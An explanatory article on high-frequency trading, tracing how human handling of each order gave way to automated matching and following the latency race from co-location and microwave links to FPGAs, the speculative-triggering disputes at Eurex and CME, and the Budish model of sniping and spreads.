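# The speed race in high-frequency trading and the end of human approval for each order

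## What was human approval of an order, and how does an electronic market work?

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm's computers send and cancel very many orders and profit depends on low latency. Latency is the delay between an event, such as a price change, and the firm's order reaching the exchange. HFT is one form of algorithmic trading, in which a program rather than a person decides what to buy or sell, how much and when. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's newsletter *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites an estimate by the research firm TABB Group that algorithmic trading rose from 30 per cent of US share volume in 2005 to about 70 per cent in 2009. Only 2 per cent of the country's 20,000 trading firms accounted for this trading.

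High-frequency trading firms race each other to the exchange, and the winner may lead by a few millionths of a second. Nobody can read an order in that time, let alone judge it. On the New York Stock Exchange in the 1970s, an order passed through several people before it became a trade. How much the market lost when those people were no longer involved depends on what they did with the orders.

### One order in the 1970s

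In 1962, a client who wanted to buy 100 shares might ring a branch office of a brokerage firm, which trades on behalf of others, and an employee would write the order down. A market order was to trade at once at the best price available, while a limit order named the worst price the client would accept. A discretionary order left the time and the price to the broker. *Exchange Markets* (1963), part of a study of the securities industry by its US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the order's route from the branch office. For ordinary lots of 100 shares, the route changed little until the later 1970s, when the New York Stock Exchange introduced an order-delivery system. Keith and Grody, in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange*, call that system the exchange's first success in automating support for trading.

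The branch employee knew the client and so had the best chance of catching a foolish or mistaken order. *Rule 405. Diligence as to Accounts*, an old New York Stock Exchange rule that FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, has since retired, required firms to use due diligence to learn the essential facts about "every customer, every order". It required a manager or senior officer to approve the opening of an account in writing, but did not require such approval for each order.

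The branch sent the order by wire or telephone to the firm's trading desk, or order room, in New York. The staff's job there was to pass it on to the exchange floor, but they could hold it and call the branch back. At some firms, branches already bypassed the desk and sent orders by teletype straight to the firm's clerks on the floor, and the head office learned of each order from a duplicate machine.

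A floor clerk wrote the order on a slip of paper, or tore it off the teletype receiver, and called the firm's floor broker by flashing a number on a large board. The exchange did not let clerks walk about the floor or execute orders, so a clerk could do little with an order except query it. The floor broker took the slip to the post, the fixed spot where that stock traded, and asked for the current prices. The broker then agreed a trade aloud with another broker or with the specialist, a member whom the exchange had put in charge of the market in that stock. The floor broker had a duty to get the best price within the client's terms, and with a discretionary order could also choose when to trade. If the client's limit was too far from the current price, the specialist kept the order in a book until the price reached the limit.

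In 1975, an order took "several minutes to an hour" to get from branch office to trading desk to floor broker, according to a 1994 SEC report quoted in Vahey and Oppenheimer's *The Need For Speed*. In *A Failure of Communication*, Nowak (1993) counted at least five human contacts to get an order to the floor and execute it, and seventeen for the whole trade, including the seller's side and the reports back to both clients.

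So several people had minutes in which they could have stopped the order, but *Exchange Markets* mentions no point where anyone had to sign it off. People allowed it by passing it along. Nowak calls the floor broker "merely a conduit" because the market usually set the price. He was arguing for the closure of the trading floor and had reason to play the broker down, but he grants that a good broker's sense of timing mattered, particularly for an order large enough to disturb the market.

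### Three acts that people call approval

People who say that a human used to approve each order may mean any of three acts, done by people in different jobs.

One is the trader's decision to buy or sell at all. In the example above, the client makes it; a firm that trades with its own money employs traders to make it. A program can take over part of this decision. MacKenzie (2015) describes a mutual fund manager who, on 6 May 2010, started an algorithm on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automated trading system, with settings that would quickly sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. The manager decided on the sale and the settings, and the algorithm then worked out the individual orders without a person deciding on each one.

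The broker's review was a second check on an order by someone other than the person who had decided to place it. The branch employee was in the best position to do this, and the order-room staff and the floor broker could check the order later. A reviewer could ask whether the order suited the client and whether the order slip matched what the client meant.

The last act is enforcing a risk limit. A risk manager sets a ceiling in advance, for example on the size of a single order or on the credit a client may use, and the firm blocks any order that would exceed it. The risk manager therefore approves the limit, and may never see the orders that stay within it. The limit mainly protects the broker, which has to pay if a client cannot. Clark and Ranjan (2012), in *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, interviewed five such firms. All five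 capped order size, three capped the position a client could build up during the day, and three capped credit. When a client breached a limit, software alerted the firm's staff, who might call the client to ask what had happened. Depending on how serious the breach was, the software or the staff could shut off the client's trading. The firms reviewed their limits at intervals ranging from intraday to quarterly.

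A typing error shows how a trader's decision, a broker's review and a credit limit differ. Suppose a trader decides to spend $10,000 on 1,000 shares at $10 each, but types 10,000 shares. A broker who knows the trader may notice that a $100,000 order is out of character and phone to check. A credit limit of $500,000 will let the order through.

Human approval of an order, in the strict sense, means that a person sees that particular order and allows it before it goes to the market. A trader's decision or a broker's review can qualify, but a risk limit normally doesn't, even when a person chose it carefully.

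### The order book and the matching engine

An electronic exchange does without the post and the brokers who gathered round it. In their place it keeps a limit order book, which is a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A computer called the matching engine takes incoming orders one at a time and pairs buyers with sellers. Suppose that the book for one share looks like this:

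| Side | Price | Shares | Time of arrival | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 | 10:00:03 | D |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 | 10:00:07 | C |
| Buy | $10.00 | 300 | 10:00:01 | A |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 | 10:00:05 | B |
| Buy | $9.99 | 1,000 | 09:59:40 | E |

If the highest price a buyer offers is $10.00 and the lowest price a seller will accept is $10.02, the bid-ask spread is the two-cent gap between them. Traders often express the spread in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent, and this one is about 20 basis points.

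Now a market order arrives to sell 500 shares. The engine starts with the highest buying price, $10.00, where A and B are both waiting. A came first, so A buys all 300 shares it asked for. B buys the remaining 200 and still has an order for 200 in the book. E gets nothing, although its order is the oldest, because its price is a cent lower. This rule is called price-time priority. If B's order had arrived before A's, B would have bought 400 shares and A only 100.

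Another firm can get ahead of A by offering a higher price. An offer to buy at $10.01 would go to the front and narrow the spread to one cent. To get ahead at the same price, the firm's offer must arrive before A's. The same engine processes cancellations in the same sequence as orders, so if A tries to withdraw its offer but the sell order arrives first, A still buys the shares.

The trading floor had a time rule too, but it was cruder. According to *Exchange Markets*, the earliest bid at a given price had first claim, but after each trade all the other orders on the floor counted as if they had arrived together. Larger bids then went ahead of smaller ones, and brokers whose bids were each big enough to take everything on offer flipped a coin. An engine that handles one message at a time has no ties, so an order that arrives even a millionth of a second before another at the same price goes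 ahead of it.

Some of the firms in the book don't particularly want to own the share or get rid of it. A market maker, also called a liquidity provider, posts offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the difference. A firm that had posted both the $10.00 and the $10.02 offers in the table would make two cents on every share it bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one. The risk is that the price moves while the firm is holding shares, or before it can change its offers. On the New York floor, making a market was part of the specialist's job. *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that specialists had to buy or sell when no one else would do so near the market price, and had to stay out when customers were ready to trade at or near that price.

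The spread is what other people pay to trade immediately. Vahey and Oppenheimer report that a human market maker's spread was sometimes as wide as 25 cents in the early 1990s, and that two decades later the spread was often a single cent. Faster trading can't be the only cause, because a spread cannot be narrower than the smallest step in price, and US markets priced shares in fractions of a dollar until they began moving to cents in 2000.

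### How the broker's staff left the path

The number of people handling each order fell gradually. By the early 1990s, New York's order-delivery system sent orders directly from the broker's keyboard to the specialist's post, which by Nowak's count removed eight of the seventeen human contacts. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* quotes the economist Larry Harris as saying that specialists of that period "still had to basically press the button", a step that a matching engine eliminates.

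Clark and Ranjan report that people's role also shrank on the client's side. Clients used to send orders to the broker by telephone or other electronic means, and the broker's staff executed them on the floor. Then brokers began to give clients trading screens on which they could point and click. Some clients found even those screens too slow, so brokers and exchanges let them connect with systems the clients had built or bought.

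Two terms describe the results, and the SEC (2010) defined both when it adopted a rule on access to markets. With direct market access, a client's orders pass through the broker's systems on their way to the exchange, but no one at the broker re-enters them. With sponsored access, the orders go to the exchange under the broker's identifier without passing through the broker's systems at all. The identifier is the code that tells the exchange which member an order belongs to, and the broker is legally responsible for everything that arrives under it. Clients liked these arrangements because they cut delay and cost, and because they helped to keep a trading strategy secret. (The words shift from market to market: the Chicago Fed notes that people in futures trading used "direct market access" for a connection with no checks on it.)

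Under both direct market access and sponsored access, nobody at the broker reviews individual orders. With direct market access, orders pass through the broker's computers, which can check each one against risk limits. With sponsored access, they bypass those computers, so the check has to run elsewhere, such as at the exchange or in an outside vendor's software. If nobody runs a check, the client has what the industry calls naked access, which the SEC's rule ended in US securities markets in 2011.

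When the client is itself an HFT firm, its program also makes the trader's decision for each order, so no one sees the order before it trades. As the Chicago Fed points out, people still write and test the programs, switch them on and off, and decide who has access to them.

### From seconds to nanoseconds

These delays are measured in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), microseconds (millionths) and nanoseconds (billionths). If a nanosecond lasted a second, a microsecond would last about 17 minutes, a millisecond about eleven and a half days, and a second nearly 32 years.

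Most of the early gains in speed were measured in seconds, long enough for a person to notice. Nowak reports that in 1992 New York's automated system executed a market order and reported back within 30 seconds on average. Vahey and Oppenheimer put the exchange's average execution time at more than 10 seconds in 2005 and at a fraction of a second by 2009. In 2010 the Chicago Fed was giving latency in microseconds, and firms that wanted to save a few more microseconds were renting space beside the exchanges' matching engines, which is called co-location.

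## How did firms cut their delay from milliseconds to nanoseconds?

A firm with servers beside a stock exchange in New Jersey loses time in four places when it reacts to a price change in Chicago. The news has to travel from Chicago to New Jersey. Radios and switches along the way each add a little delay. The firm's computers have to work out whether to trade. Finally, the order has to pass through the exchange's gateway, the entrance to its systems, before the matching engine can process it.

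In 2010 signals took about seven milliseconds to cover the distance one way and everything else took far less time, so firms made their biggest gains by shortening the journey. Later they competed to save microseconds inside their own computers and nanoseconds inside the exchange's network.

### Renting a place beside the matching engine

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 20 cm per nanosecond. An order sent from an office 10 km away therefore arrives about 50 microseconds after one sent at the same moment from inside the exchange's data centre. Firms can avoid this delay through co-location, which means renting space for their servers in the data centre. Inside the building, 50 metres of extra cable would still put a firm 250 nanoseconds behind its neighbour, so exchanges commonly give their tenants cables of equal length and coil up the slack for those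 nearest the matching engine.

A co-located firm is no faster than the other tenants, and it loses its lead over an outsider when the outsider moves in too. It has to keep paying because leaving would make it slower than the firms that stayed.

The exchange can also disrupt these arrangements by moving its matching engine. Around 2010 CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, moved its engine from Chicago to Aurora, Illinois, but its tenants' servers stayed in Chicago until January 2012. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, estimate that moving these servers to Aurora saved some firms up to half a millisecond, because their data no longer had to travel to Chicago and back before going on to New Jersey.

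### From Chicago to New Jersey by glass and by air

Co-location does not shorten the distance between two exchanges. Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Aurora, while the shares themselves trade in data centres in New Jersey, and futures prices usually change first. Laughlin and colleagues attribute between 15 and 20 per cent of all trading in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, to firms reacting to those futures. A firm that learns of a change first can trade before others have adjusted their prices.

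In August 2010, Spread Networks began selling capacity on a new fibre line between Chicago and Carteret, New Jersey, where Nasdaq has its matching engine. The line ran 1,331 km along a route as straight as the company could make it, and reportedly cost 300 million dollars. Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in fibre, so it needs about 6.7 milliseconds to cover that distance, which agrees with the 6.65 milliseconds the company quoted. The fastest previous route had taken between 7.25 and 7.95 milliseconds.

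Even in a perfectly straight fibre, light would take 5.9 milliseconds to travel the 1,179 km between Aurora and Carteret. Microwaves in air travel at almost the full speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and cover the same distance in 3.93 milliseconds.

AT&T had opened a microwave relay between New York and Chicago in 1949, with 34 hops from tower to tower. The Earth's curve limits a hop to about 70 km over flat ground, so a route between the two markets needs about 20 hops or more. At each tower, a radio has to receive the signal and send it on. Most radios on sale in 2010 took many tens of microseconds to do this, and some took thousands, because their makers had designed them for reliability and capacity. A delay of 100 microseconds at every tower would have eliminated microwave's speed advantage over fibre. Within two years, at least thirteen manufacturers had developed equipment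 for customers who wanted short delays, and some advertised radios that took less than 10 microseconds.

Microwave operators need licences from the US communications regulator, which publishes them. Laughlin and colleagues used the licences to reconstruct fifteen networks between the Chicago area and New Jersey, and worked out how far each one fell short of the ideal:

extra delay = (number of hops × delay per radio) + (extra distance ÷ speed of light)

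If each radio adds 10 microseconds, the 20 hops in the network licensed to Jefferson Microwave add 200 microseconds. Its route is 9 km longer than the shortest path, which adds another 30, so the network is 230 microseconds slower than light in a straight line. On the same assumption, the network licensed to SW Networks was 1,270 microseconds slower, because it had 77 hops and a detour of 150 km.

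| Link | Length of route | One-way time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fibre before August 2010 | | 7.25 to 7.95 ms |
| Spread Networks' fibre, 2010 | 1,331 km | about 6.7 ms |
| SW Networks' microwave route, 2012 | 1,340 km | about 5.2 ms |
| Jefferson Microwave's route, 2012 | 1,195 km | about 4.2 ms |
| Light in a straight line, Aurora to Carteret | 1,179 km | 3.93 ms |

(The end points differ by some tens of kilometres, so the times are only roughly comparable.)

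Each hop cost up to 250,000 dollars to build, so poorly planned networks were generally both slower and more expensive. By the same estimate, a firm that started from the best of these routes could have come within 0.1 milliseconds of light's travel time for about 5 million dollars more.

All fifteen microwave networks together could carry only about 3.4 gigabits per second, while a fibre route carries terabits. But a firm trading SPY against the futures mainly needs to know whether the futures price has just gone up or down, which takes an average of about one bit per second over a trading day. Microwave links also fail in heavy rain, which later gave economists a natural experiment.

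### Measuring the fall from market data

Laughlin and colleagues looked for the effect of the firms' links in the exchanges' records over 558 trading days, from April 2010 to August 2012. They did this because the firms kept the links secret, and a licence does not prove that a network is running.

The researchers first marked every millisecond in the Aurora records in which the futures price had changed. A typical day had about 10,000 rises. For each rise, they examined Nasdaq's order book for SPY from 30 milliseconds before to 30 milliseconds after. They counted the shares that traders added to offers to buy near the current price, plus those that disappeared from the offers to sell. For falls in the futures price, they reversed the signs. A single event shows very little because traders have many reasons to change an order, but averaging thousands of events cancels out the unrelated changes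 and makes the reaction to Chicago clear. On one ordinary day in February 2012, the average reaction in the seventh millisecond was about 800 shares.

The start of the reaction shows when the news arrived. In spring 2010, the reaction began in the seventh or eighth millisecond. It began 1 to 1.5 milliseconds earlier at about the time Spread's line opened, then its start gradually moved from 6 or 7 milliseconds in autumn 2010 to 3 or 4 in August 2012. Overall, one-way communication time fell by about 3 milliseconds.

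The records contain no information about which link a firm used, so the attribution to fibre and then microwave rests on timing and on the match with the licences. Subtracting 3 milliseconds from 7.25 leaves 4.25, close to the 4.2 that the formula gives for the best network. In the 2012 data, however, some of the reaction starts before 3.93 milliseconds have passed, which is too early for any signal to have arrived. Either firms in New Jersey had become able to predict the next move in Chicago, or some firms were sending orders to both places at prearranged moments. Part of the later speed-up may therefore have come from better guessing.

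The measurements also show roughly how long a lead lasted. Spread's customers had the fastest known link from August 2010. The first microwave network got its last licence that autumn and may have been running by early 2011, and perhaps half a dozen were operating by the middle of 2012. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that to capture 95 per cent of the profit available from trading SPY on news from Chicago, a firm needed a time of 8 milliseconds at the start of the period and 5 by the end. Spread had by then cut its time to 6.55 milliseconds, which was no longer fast enough.

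Private investors had paid for Spread's line and hoped to recover the money by leasing capacity to trading firms, some of which also bought the equipment to send signals over their own strands. In 2017 the telecommunications company Zayo agreed to buy Spread for 127 million dollars, less than half the line's reported cost. Some of the microwave networks belonged to specialist carriers, and others to companies that seem to have existed to hide the trading firms behind them. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that building the fibre line and the microwave networks and running them for five years cost more than 500 million dollars in total.

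### Hollow fibre, shortwave and satellites

Once firms used microwave links, they could cut at most about another quarter of a millisecond from the delay on this route. Newer transmission media matter more where nobody can build towers, or where a firm needs to send more data than a radio link can carry.

Hollow-core fibre guides light through a channel of air or vacuum, so the signal travels at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. Laughlin and colleagues mentioned it in 2013 only as a prospect, but trading firms have since used it for short stretches, such as the last few kilometres between a tower and a data centre. A signal would take about 4.4 milliseconds to travel Spread's entire route through hollow-core fibre. That is slightly slower than the best towers, but the fibre would have far more capacity and rain would not disrupt it.

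Across oceans, ordinary cable is still the standard. A 6,021 km cable between New York and London, under construction in 2012 at a cost of about 300 million dollars, was meant to save about 6 milliseconds on that route. Light takes about 30 milliseconds to travel through it. Shortwave radio can cross the same ocean without towers because the upper atmosphere reflects it back to the ground, but it carries little data and depends on atmospheric conditions. Satellites about 550 km up that pass signals to one another by laser could in principle connect the two cities in a little over 20 milliseconds. Between Chicago and New Jersey, satellites would be slower than the towers because the signal has to travel up to orbit and back, which would take about 5.5 milliseconds even through a single satellite midway.

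Carriers are also still looking for shorter cable routes. In November 2026, Avelacom, a carrier that serves financial firms, announced a round trip of 170.85 milliseconds between Sydney and the CME data centre in Illinois (Telecompaper, *Avelacom launches fibre route between Sydney and CME data centre in Illinois*). That is about 85 milliseconds each way, while light travelling in a straight line would take about 50. The carrier pays for such a route and charges trading firms to use it, and those firms stay ahead until another carrier finds a more direct path.

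### Trading logic in a chip

An ordinary processor works through a program one instruction after another, and the operating system may interrupt it at any moment. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange. A firm can use one to turn a simple trading rule, such as "if the futures price rises, buy SPY at the current offer", into a fixed path of circuits between the incoming network cable and the outgoing one. Market data enters at one end and an order leaves at the other without passing through the main processor. The firm's staff or its slower software choose the rule and its settings beforehand.

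The chip can also start work before a whole market message has arrived. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds to arrive, so a 100-byte message takes 80 nanoseconds. Vahey and Oppenheimer report that firms use FPGAs to begin processing the message, and even transmitting an order, during that time. Jonas Ullmann, chief operating officer of the German derivatives exchange Eurex, told them that the industry calls this speculative triggering. The chip starts sending the order before the firm's program has all the information it needs to decide whether to trade.

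Trading firms pay for the chips and the engineers. Rivals can buy the same chips, so any lead comes from a better design and lasts until somebody improves on it.

### Racing through the exchange's own network

The exchange pays for its own gateways and matching engine, and recovers the cost through fees. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into trading system dynamics* (2018) reports that an upgrade at Eurex's parent company cut the median time between a request and the exchange's response by 8 microseconds, to 52. Such an upgrade helps every customer about equally, so a firm gains a lead only by getting its message through the entrance before its rivals do. Jakubowski's *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures* (2026) reports that industry executives at an October 2026 webinar warned trading venues against judging technology by headline latency, although their concern was whether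 systems would hold up under growing volumes and round-the-clock trading.

An order travels in a packet inside a frame, which begins with a short preamble and the addresses and ends with a checksum that lets the receiver detect damage. A later edition of Deutsche Börse's *Insights into trading system dynamics* explains that the exchange's switches work in "cut-through" mode, which means they start passing a frame on before all of it has arrived. The first bytes therefore reserve a place on the path to the next switch. A firm can gain an advantage by starting to send before it has decided whether to trade, then deciding before the frame ends.

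CME and Eurex both acted on such practices in the summer of 2020, in quite different ways.

CME introduced an automatic countermeasure against split messages. A firm could send most of an order in one packet, wait for the news and then send the rest, leaving little to transmit when speed mattered. A document for a customer practice session (CME Group 2020) gives the countermeasure's start date as 21 June 2020, and CME Group's *CME Globex Market Segment Gateway Safeguards* describes how it works. When a message arrives in more than one packet, the gateway holds it for at least 3 microseconds and holds everything else from the same connection behind it, so a complete order from another firm can overtake it. If a firm trading futures and options has more than 15 messages delayed this way, the exchange closes its connection and rejects the messages. Splitting a message saves only nanoseconds,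 so a delay of 3,000 nanoseconds makes it pointless.

Eurex accommodated the practice but tried to limit its side effects. Firms had been sending orders they did not mean to trade, only to hold a place at the switch, and these orders put a heavy load on the trading system. In July 2020, after a delay it attributed to the pandemic and the volatile markets of that March, Eurex introduced a range of "discard" addresses (Eurex, 2020). A firm that changes its mind after it has begun to send an order can address the packet to one of these addresses, and the first switch discards it.

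CME's gateway can delay only what reaches it, and a switch may discard an incomplete packet before it gets there. FX News Group's *CME Group fines Liger Investments for alleged rule violations* describes such a case. Between September 2020 and June 2021, Liger's system started to build an order as soon as market data suggested a trade. If later data contradicted this, the system stopped halfway and sent an incomplete packet to the exchange's switch. Bawa's blog post *Inside the TCP Packet Splitting Exploit* (2026) gives the fine as $50,000.

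### The dispute over 3.2 nanoseconds

The French trading firm Mosaic Finance accuses competitors at Eurex of going further than the exchange's rules allow. Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025) reports that the firm took its complaint to the European and German market regulators. Mosaic says rivals keep sending fragments of frames, just headers or preambles, so that the start of an order is already on the wire whenever news arrives. Eurex limits each participant to 30,000 frames per second, but according to Mosaic the fragments do not count towards the limit because they never become full frames. Mosaic calls the practice "corrupt speculative triggering".

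Mosaic alleges that speculative triggering gives firms an advantage of 3.2 nanoseconds, the time in which a 10-gigabit connection carries four bytes or light travels 64 cm through fibre. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Mosaic tried the technique over ten sessions in April and May 2024. Mosaic says that the share of races in DAX index futures in which its order landed first rose from 7 to 28 per cent, and from this it extrapolated a loss of 75 million euros a year across its strategies. Eurex permits speculative triggering and says that firms using it do not break its rules and that it has found nothing irregular.

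Both figures come from the party making the complaint. The 75 million depends on results from ten sessions in one product carrying over to everything Mosaic trades, and on competitors not responding. The rise in the hit rate is easier to believe, because when several firms are within a few nanoseconds of each other, a gain of three nanoseconds can change the order of arrival.

*Déjà Queue*, by the research firm Celent, puts the price of one order-entry connection to Eurex at 72,000 euros a year and reports Mosaic's claim that the technique requires three times the usual number of connections. Trading firms would pay for the extra connections and Eurex would collect the fees, which Mosaic says is why Eurex tolerated the practice.

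Global Trading reported that in early 2026 the New York Stock Exchange, the Hong Kong exchange and the US exchange operator Cboe clarified that they ban the technique, although in March the SEC suspended Cboe's rule under pressure from PTG, a group that represents trading firms. Eurex still denied that the practice existed, but announced that it would monitor packets instead of frames from April 2026. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* believed that this would end the practice. If they and Mosaic are right, the advantage lasted about four years, far longer than the lead Spread's customers got from a 300-million-dollar cable.

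CME Group tightened its rules in August 2026. Its *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) forbids incomplete frames, deliberate checksum errors and any irregular messaging meant to reserve priority on the network or gain time. It also forbids sending a packet to an invalid destination to abort a speculative order. Eurex has provided an address for aborted orders since 2020, so CME could discipline a firm for roughly the same practice that Eurex permits.

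### Moving the exchange to the cloud

CME is also preparing to move the matching engine itself. In October 2026 CME Group (2026) announced that it had completed initial performance tests of Globex, its electronic trading platform, in the cloud. *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that round trips were faster in the tests. Globex is due to move to a private Google data-centre region in Chicago, where clients will be able to choose familiar co-location, rented cloud machines or a mixture of the two, according to CME Group's *CME Globex on Google Cloud*. CME expects to give at least 18 months' notice before any market moves, according to FX News Group's *Listed derivatives on CME Globex to migrate*. Google has also invited CME's clients to a test programme in Dallas, from July 2026, to try its AI chips close to Globex matching engines, as FX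 News Group's *CME issues updates regarding CME Globex Migration to Google Cloud* reports.

Trading firms are wary of moving matching engines to the cloud. PTG's *Recommendations for Matching Engine Migration to Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) argues that matching on an exchange's own premises is fairest, and that exchanges should offer cloud access only as an addition to co-location and custom hardware. Firms that have spent heavily on custom hardware would naturally prefer to keep using it. But PTG also warns that a new location could start a new race between cities, and CME's last move supports this. Spread built its line to a building in Chicago, and at about the time the line opened, CME moved its matching engine to Aurora, some 60 km further from New Jersey.

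## Why does a lead of a few microseconds pay?

Prices on other exchanges can change from one millisecond to the next, but a company's prospects do not change in a few microseconds. A firm that cuts its delay by that much therefore learns nothing new about what a share is worth. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, notes that companies publish quarterly earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, after the market has closed.

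The S&P 500 futures and the index fund SPY are worth almost the same thing and trade in separate order books. Over an hour or a minute, their prices move together almost perfectly. But an early version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), reports that in 2011 the median correlation between the two was only about 0.09 over 10 milliseconds and below 0.01 over one millisecond. It stayed near zero even after the researchers allowed for the time light takes to travel between the two markets. On 9 August 2011, for example, the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points while SPY was still at its old price. Whoever bought SPY first could sell the futures and keep the difference.

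### How a firm profits from news that everyone has

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in the published version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain this profit with a model that leaves out most of the usual reasons for a bid-ask spread. One share trades in a limit order book. Every firm can see exactly what the share is worth from a public signal, such as the futures price, and can sell it at that value without cost. Investors arrive at random, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately. Nobody has private information. A spread remains in the model, even though competition between market makers should push it to zero under these conditions.

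Suppose the share is worth $10.00 and five firms have equally fast equipment. One of them acts as market maker and offers to buy a share at $9.995 and to sell one at $10.005. (The model allows fractions of a cent.) Then the futures price rises, and the share is worth $10.03. All five firms receive this news at the same moment. The market maker's offer to sell at $10.005 is now a stale quote, an offer still in the book after news has made its price wrong.

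The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. At the same moment, the other four firms send orders to buy at $10.005. The matching engine processes messages one at a time, and if the firms have equal equipment, which of the five messages comes first is random. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. Otherwise, one of the four buys a share worth $10.03 for $10.005 and makes 2.5 cents, which the market maker loses. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage.

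The market maker has equipment as good as anyone's, but it loses the race four times out of five because its rivals send four messages and it sends only one. With N fast firms, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N.

In most markets, four buyers who all knew that something was underpriced would bid against each other until the bargain disappeared. A limit order book gives the share to the first buyer at the old price, so the firms have no reason to bid more and every reason to arrive sooner. (Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions because rivals would then have to outbid each other.)

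In a model that Glosten and Milgrom published in 1985, market makers lose money on stale or mistaken prices because some customers know more than they do. The spread has to cover those losses. Budish and colleagues derive a similar loss when everyone has the same information. They compare the snipers' profit to what the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1971 called "foreknowledge", the private gain from learning early what everyone is about to learn anyway, although the snipers in their model learn it at the same time as everyone else.

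The rule also explains why a very small lead is worth so much. If five firms are equally fast, each wins a fifth of the races. If one becomes a microsecond faster than the rest, and nothing else varies, it wins them all. It would win just as many with a lead of a nanosecond or a millisecond. In real races, delays vary a little from one message to the next, so a tiny lead makes a firm more likely to win, but not certain to. The results Mosaic reported from Eurex fit this pattern.

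Besides sniping between futures and a fund, Budish lists races between firms trading the same share on different exchanges, races to react to news releases and central bank announcements, and races to the front of the queue. The last kind exists because prices move in fixed steps, so firms often tie on price and the earliest offer trades first.

### What the market maker has to charge

The market maker can stay in business only if investors cover its losses to snipers. Let s be the spread, J the size of a jump in the share's value, N the number of fast firms, and c the amount each spends per minute on speed.

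An investor who trades pays half the spread more than the share is worth, or receives half the spread less. The market maker therefore earns s/2 from each investor. It loses money when the value jumps by more than s/2, because only then is its stale quote worth hitting. The total that snipers and market maker fight over each minute is

prize = (rate of price jumps) × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

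Here Pr(J > s/2) is the share of jumps that are big enough, and the last term is the average profit on those jumps.

Each sniper wins one race in N, so its income is the prize divided by N. New firms keep entering as long as that is more than the equipment costs, and they stop when

prize ÷ N = c

The market maker has to break even too, or it would switch to sniping. It earns the half-spreads, and it loses the race (N − 1) times out of N:

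(investor arrival rate) × s/2 − prize × (N − 1)/N = c

Multiplying the sniper's condition by N shows that the prize equals N × c, the total that all the firms spend on speed. The market maker's losses to snipers are then (N − 1) × c. It needs another c for its own equipment, so investors have to pay it N × c altogether. This gives the equilibrium:

(investor arrival rate) × s/2 = (rate of price jumps) × Pr(J > s/2) × E[J − s/2 | J > s/2] = N × c

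Investors' payments, the prize from sniping and the spending on speed are all the same amount. This is true at only one spread, because a wider spread increases what the market maker earns from investors and makes snipers' profits fewer and smaller.

Suppose that 10 investors arrive each minute, that the value jumps twice a minute and that every jump is 3 cents. All jumps are then large enough to snipe, and the first two parts of the equation become

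10 × s/2 = 2 × (3 − s/2)

The solution is s/2 = 0.5, a spread of 1 cent. Investors pay 10 × 0.5 = 5 cents a minute, the snipers' prize is 2 × 2.5 = 5 cents a minute, and the firms together spend 5 cents a minute on speed. If equipment costs each firm 1 cent a minute, there is room for five firms:

| Cents per minute | Market maker | Each of the four snipers | All five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From investors | +5 | 0 | +5 |
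| From sniping | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Spending on speed | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one trading firm gains from sniping, another loses, but the market maker passes its losses on to investors. They pay for all five sets of equipment, although they take no part in the race. In *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, Budish (2016) compares sniping to a tax on offering to trade.

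The spread is wider still for large orders. Suppose the market maker offers a second share, which only 4 of the 10 investors want. Snipers take both shares whenever the quote is stale, so the second is sniped as often as the first but brings in less than half as much business. The equation for the second share is 4 × s/2 = 2 × (3 − s/2), which gives a spread of 2 cents. Market makers therefore offer few shares at the best price.

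The same race produces many of the cancelled orders that high-frequency trading is known for. If a sniper wins in the example, the other three snipers cancel their orders and the market maker cancels its remaining quote, which makes four cancellations for one trade. If the market maker wins, there are six cancellations and no trade. So a firm can cancel most of its orders without trying to mislead anyone.

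Budish and colleagues argue that sniping makes spreads wider than they would otherwise be, not that spreads are wider than when people made markets by hand. Computers cut the cost of making markets in many ways that have nothing to do with winning races.

### Faster equipment and the same prize

The spread in the example depended on the arrival of investors and the jumps in value, not on the cost or speed of equipment. If equipment becomes half as expensive, each firm spends half a cent a minute instead of one, but ten firms enter instead of five, so total spending is still 5 cents a minute. If all five firms replace glass fibre with microwave links, the matching engine still processes one message first, and each firm still has one chance in five of having sent it. The spread stays above zero even as the time between the first and second messages shrinks to zero.

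Firms never reach a speed at which the race is over. A firm that buys the fastest available link gets a larger share of the profit until its rivals buy it too, and then the first firm to make the next improvement gets the larger share.

Prices from 2005 to 2011 fit this prediction. As Romero (2015) summarises in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, the typical opportunity to trade SPY against the futures lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but it was no less profitable. Budish and colleagues reported in an early version of their paper that the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities varied a lot, mostly with how much prices were moving.

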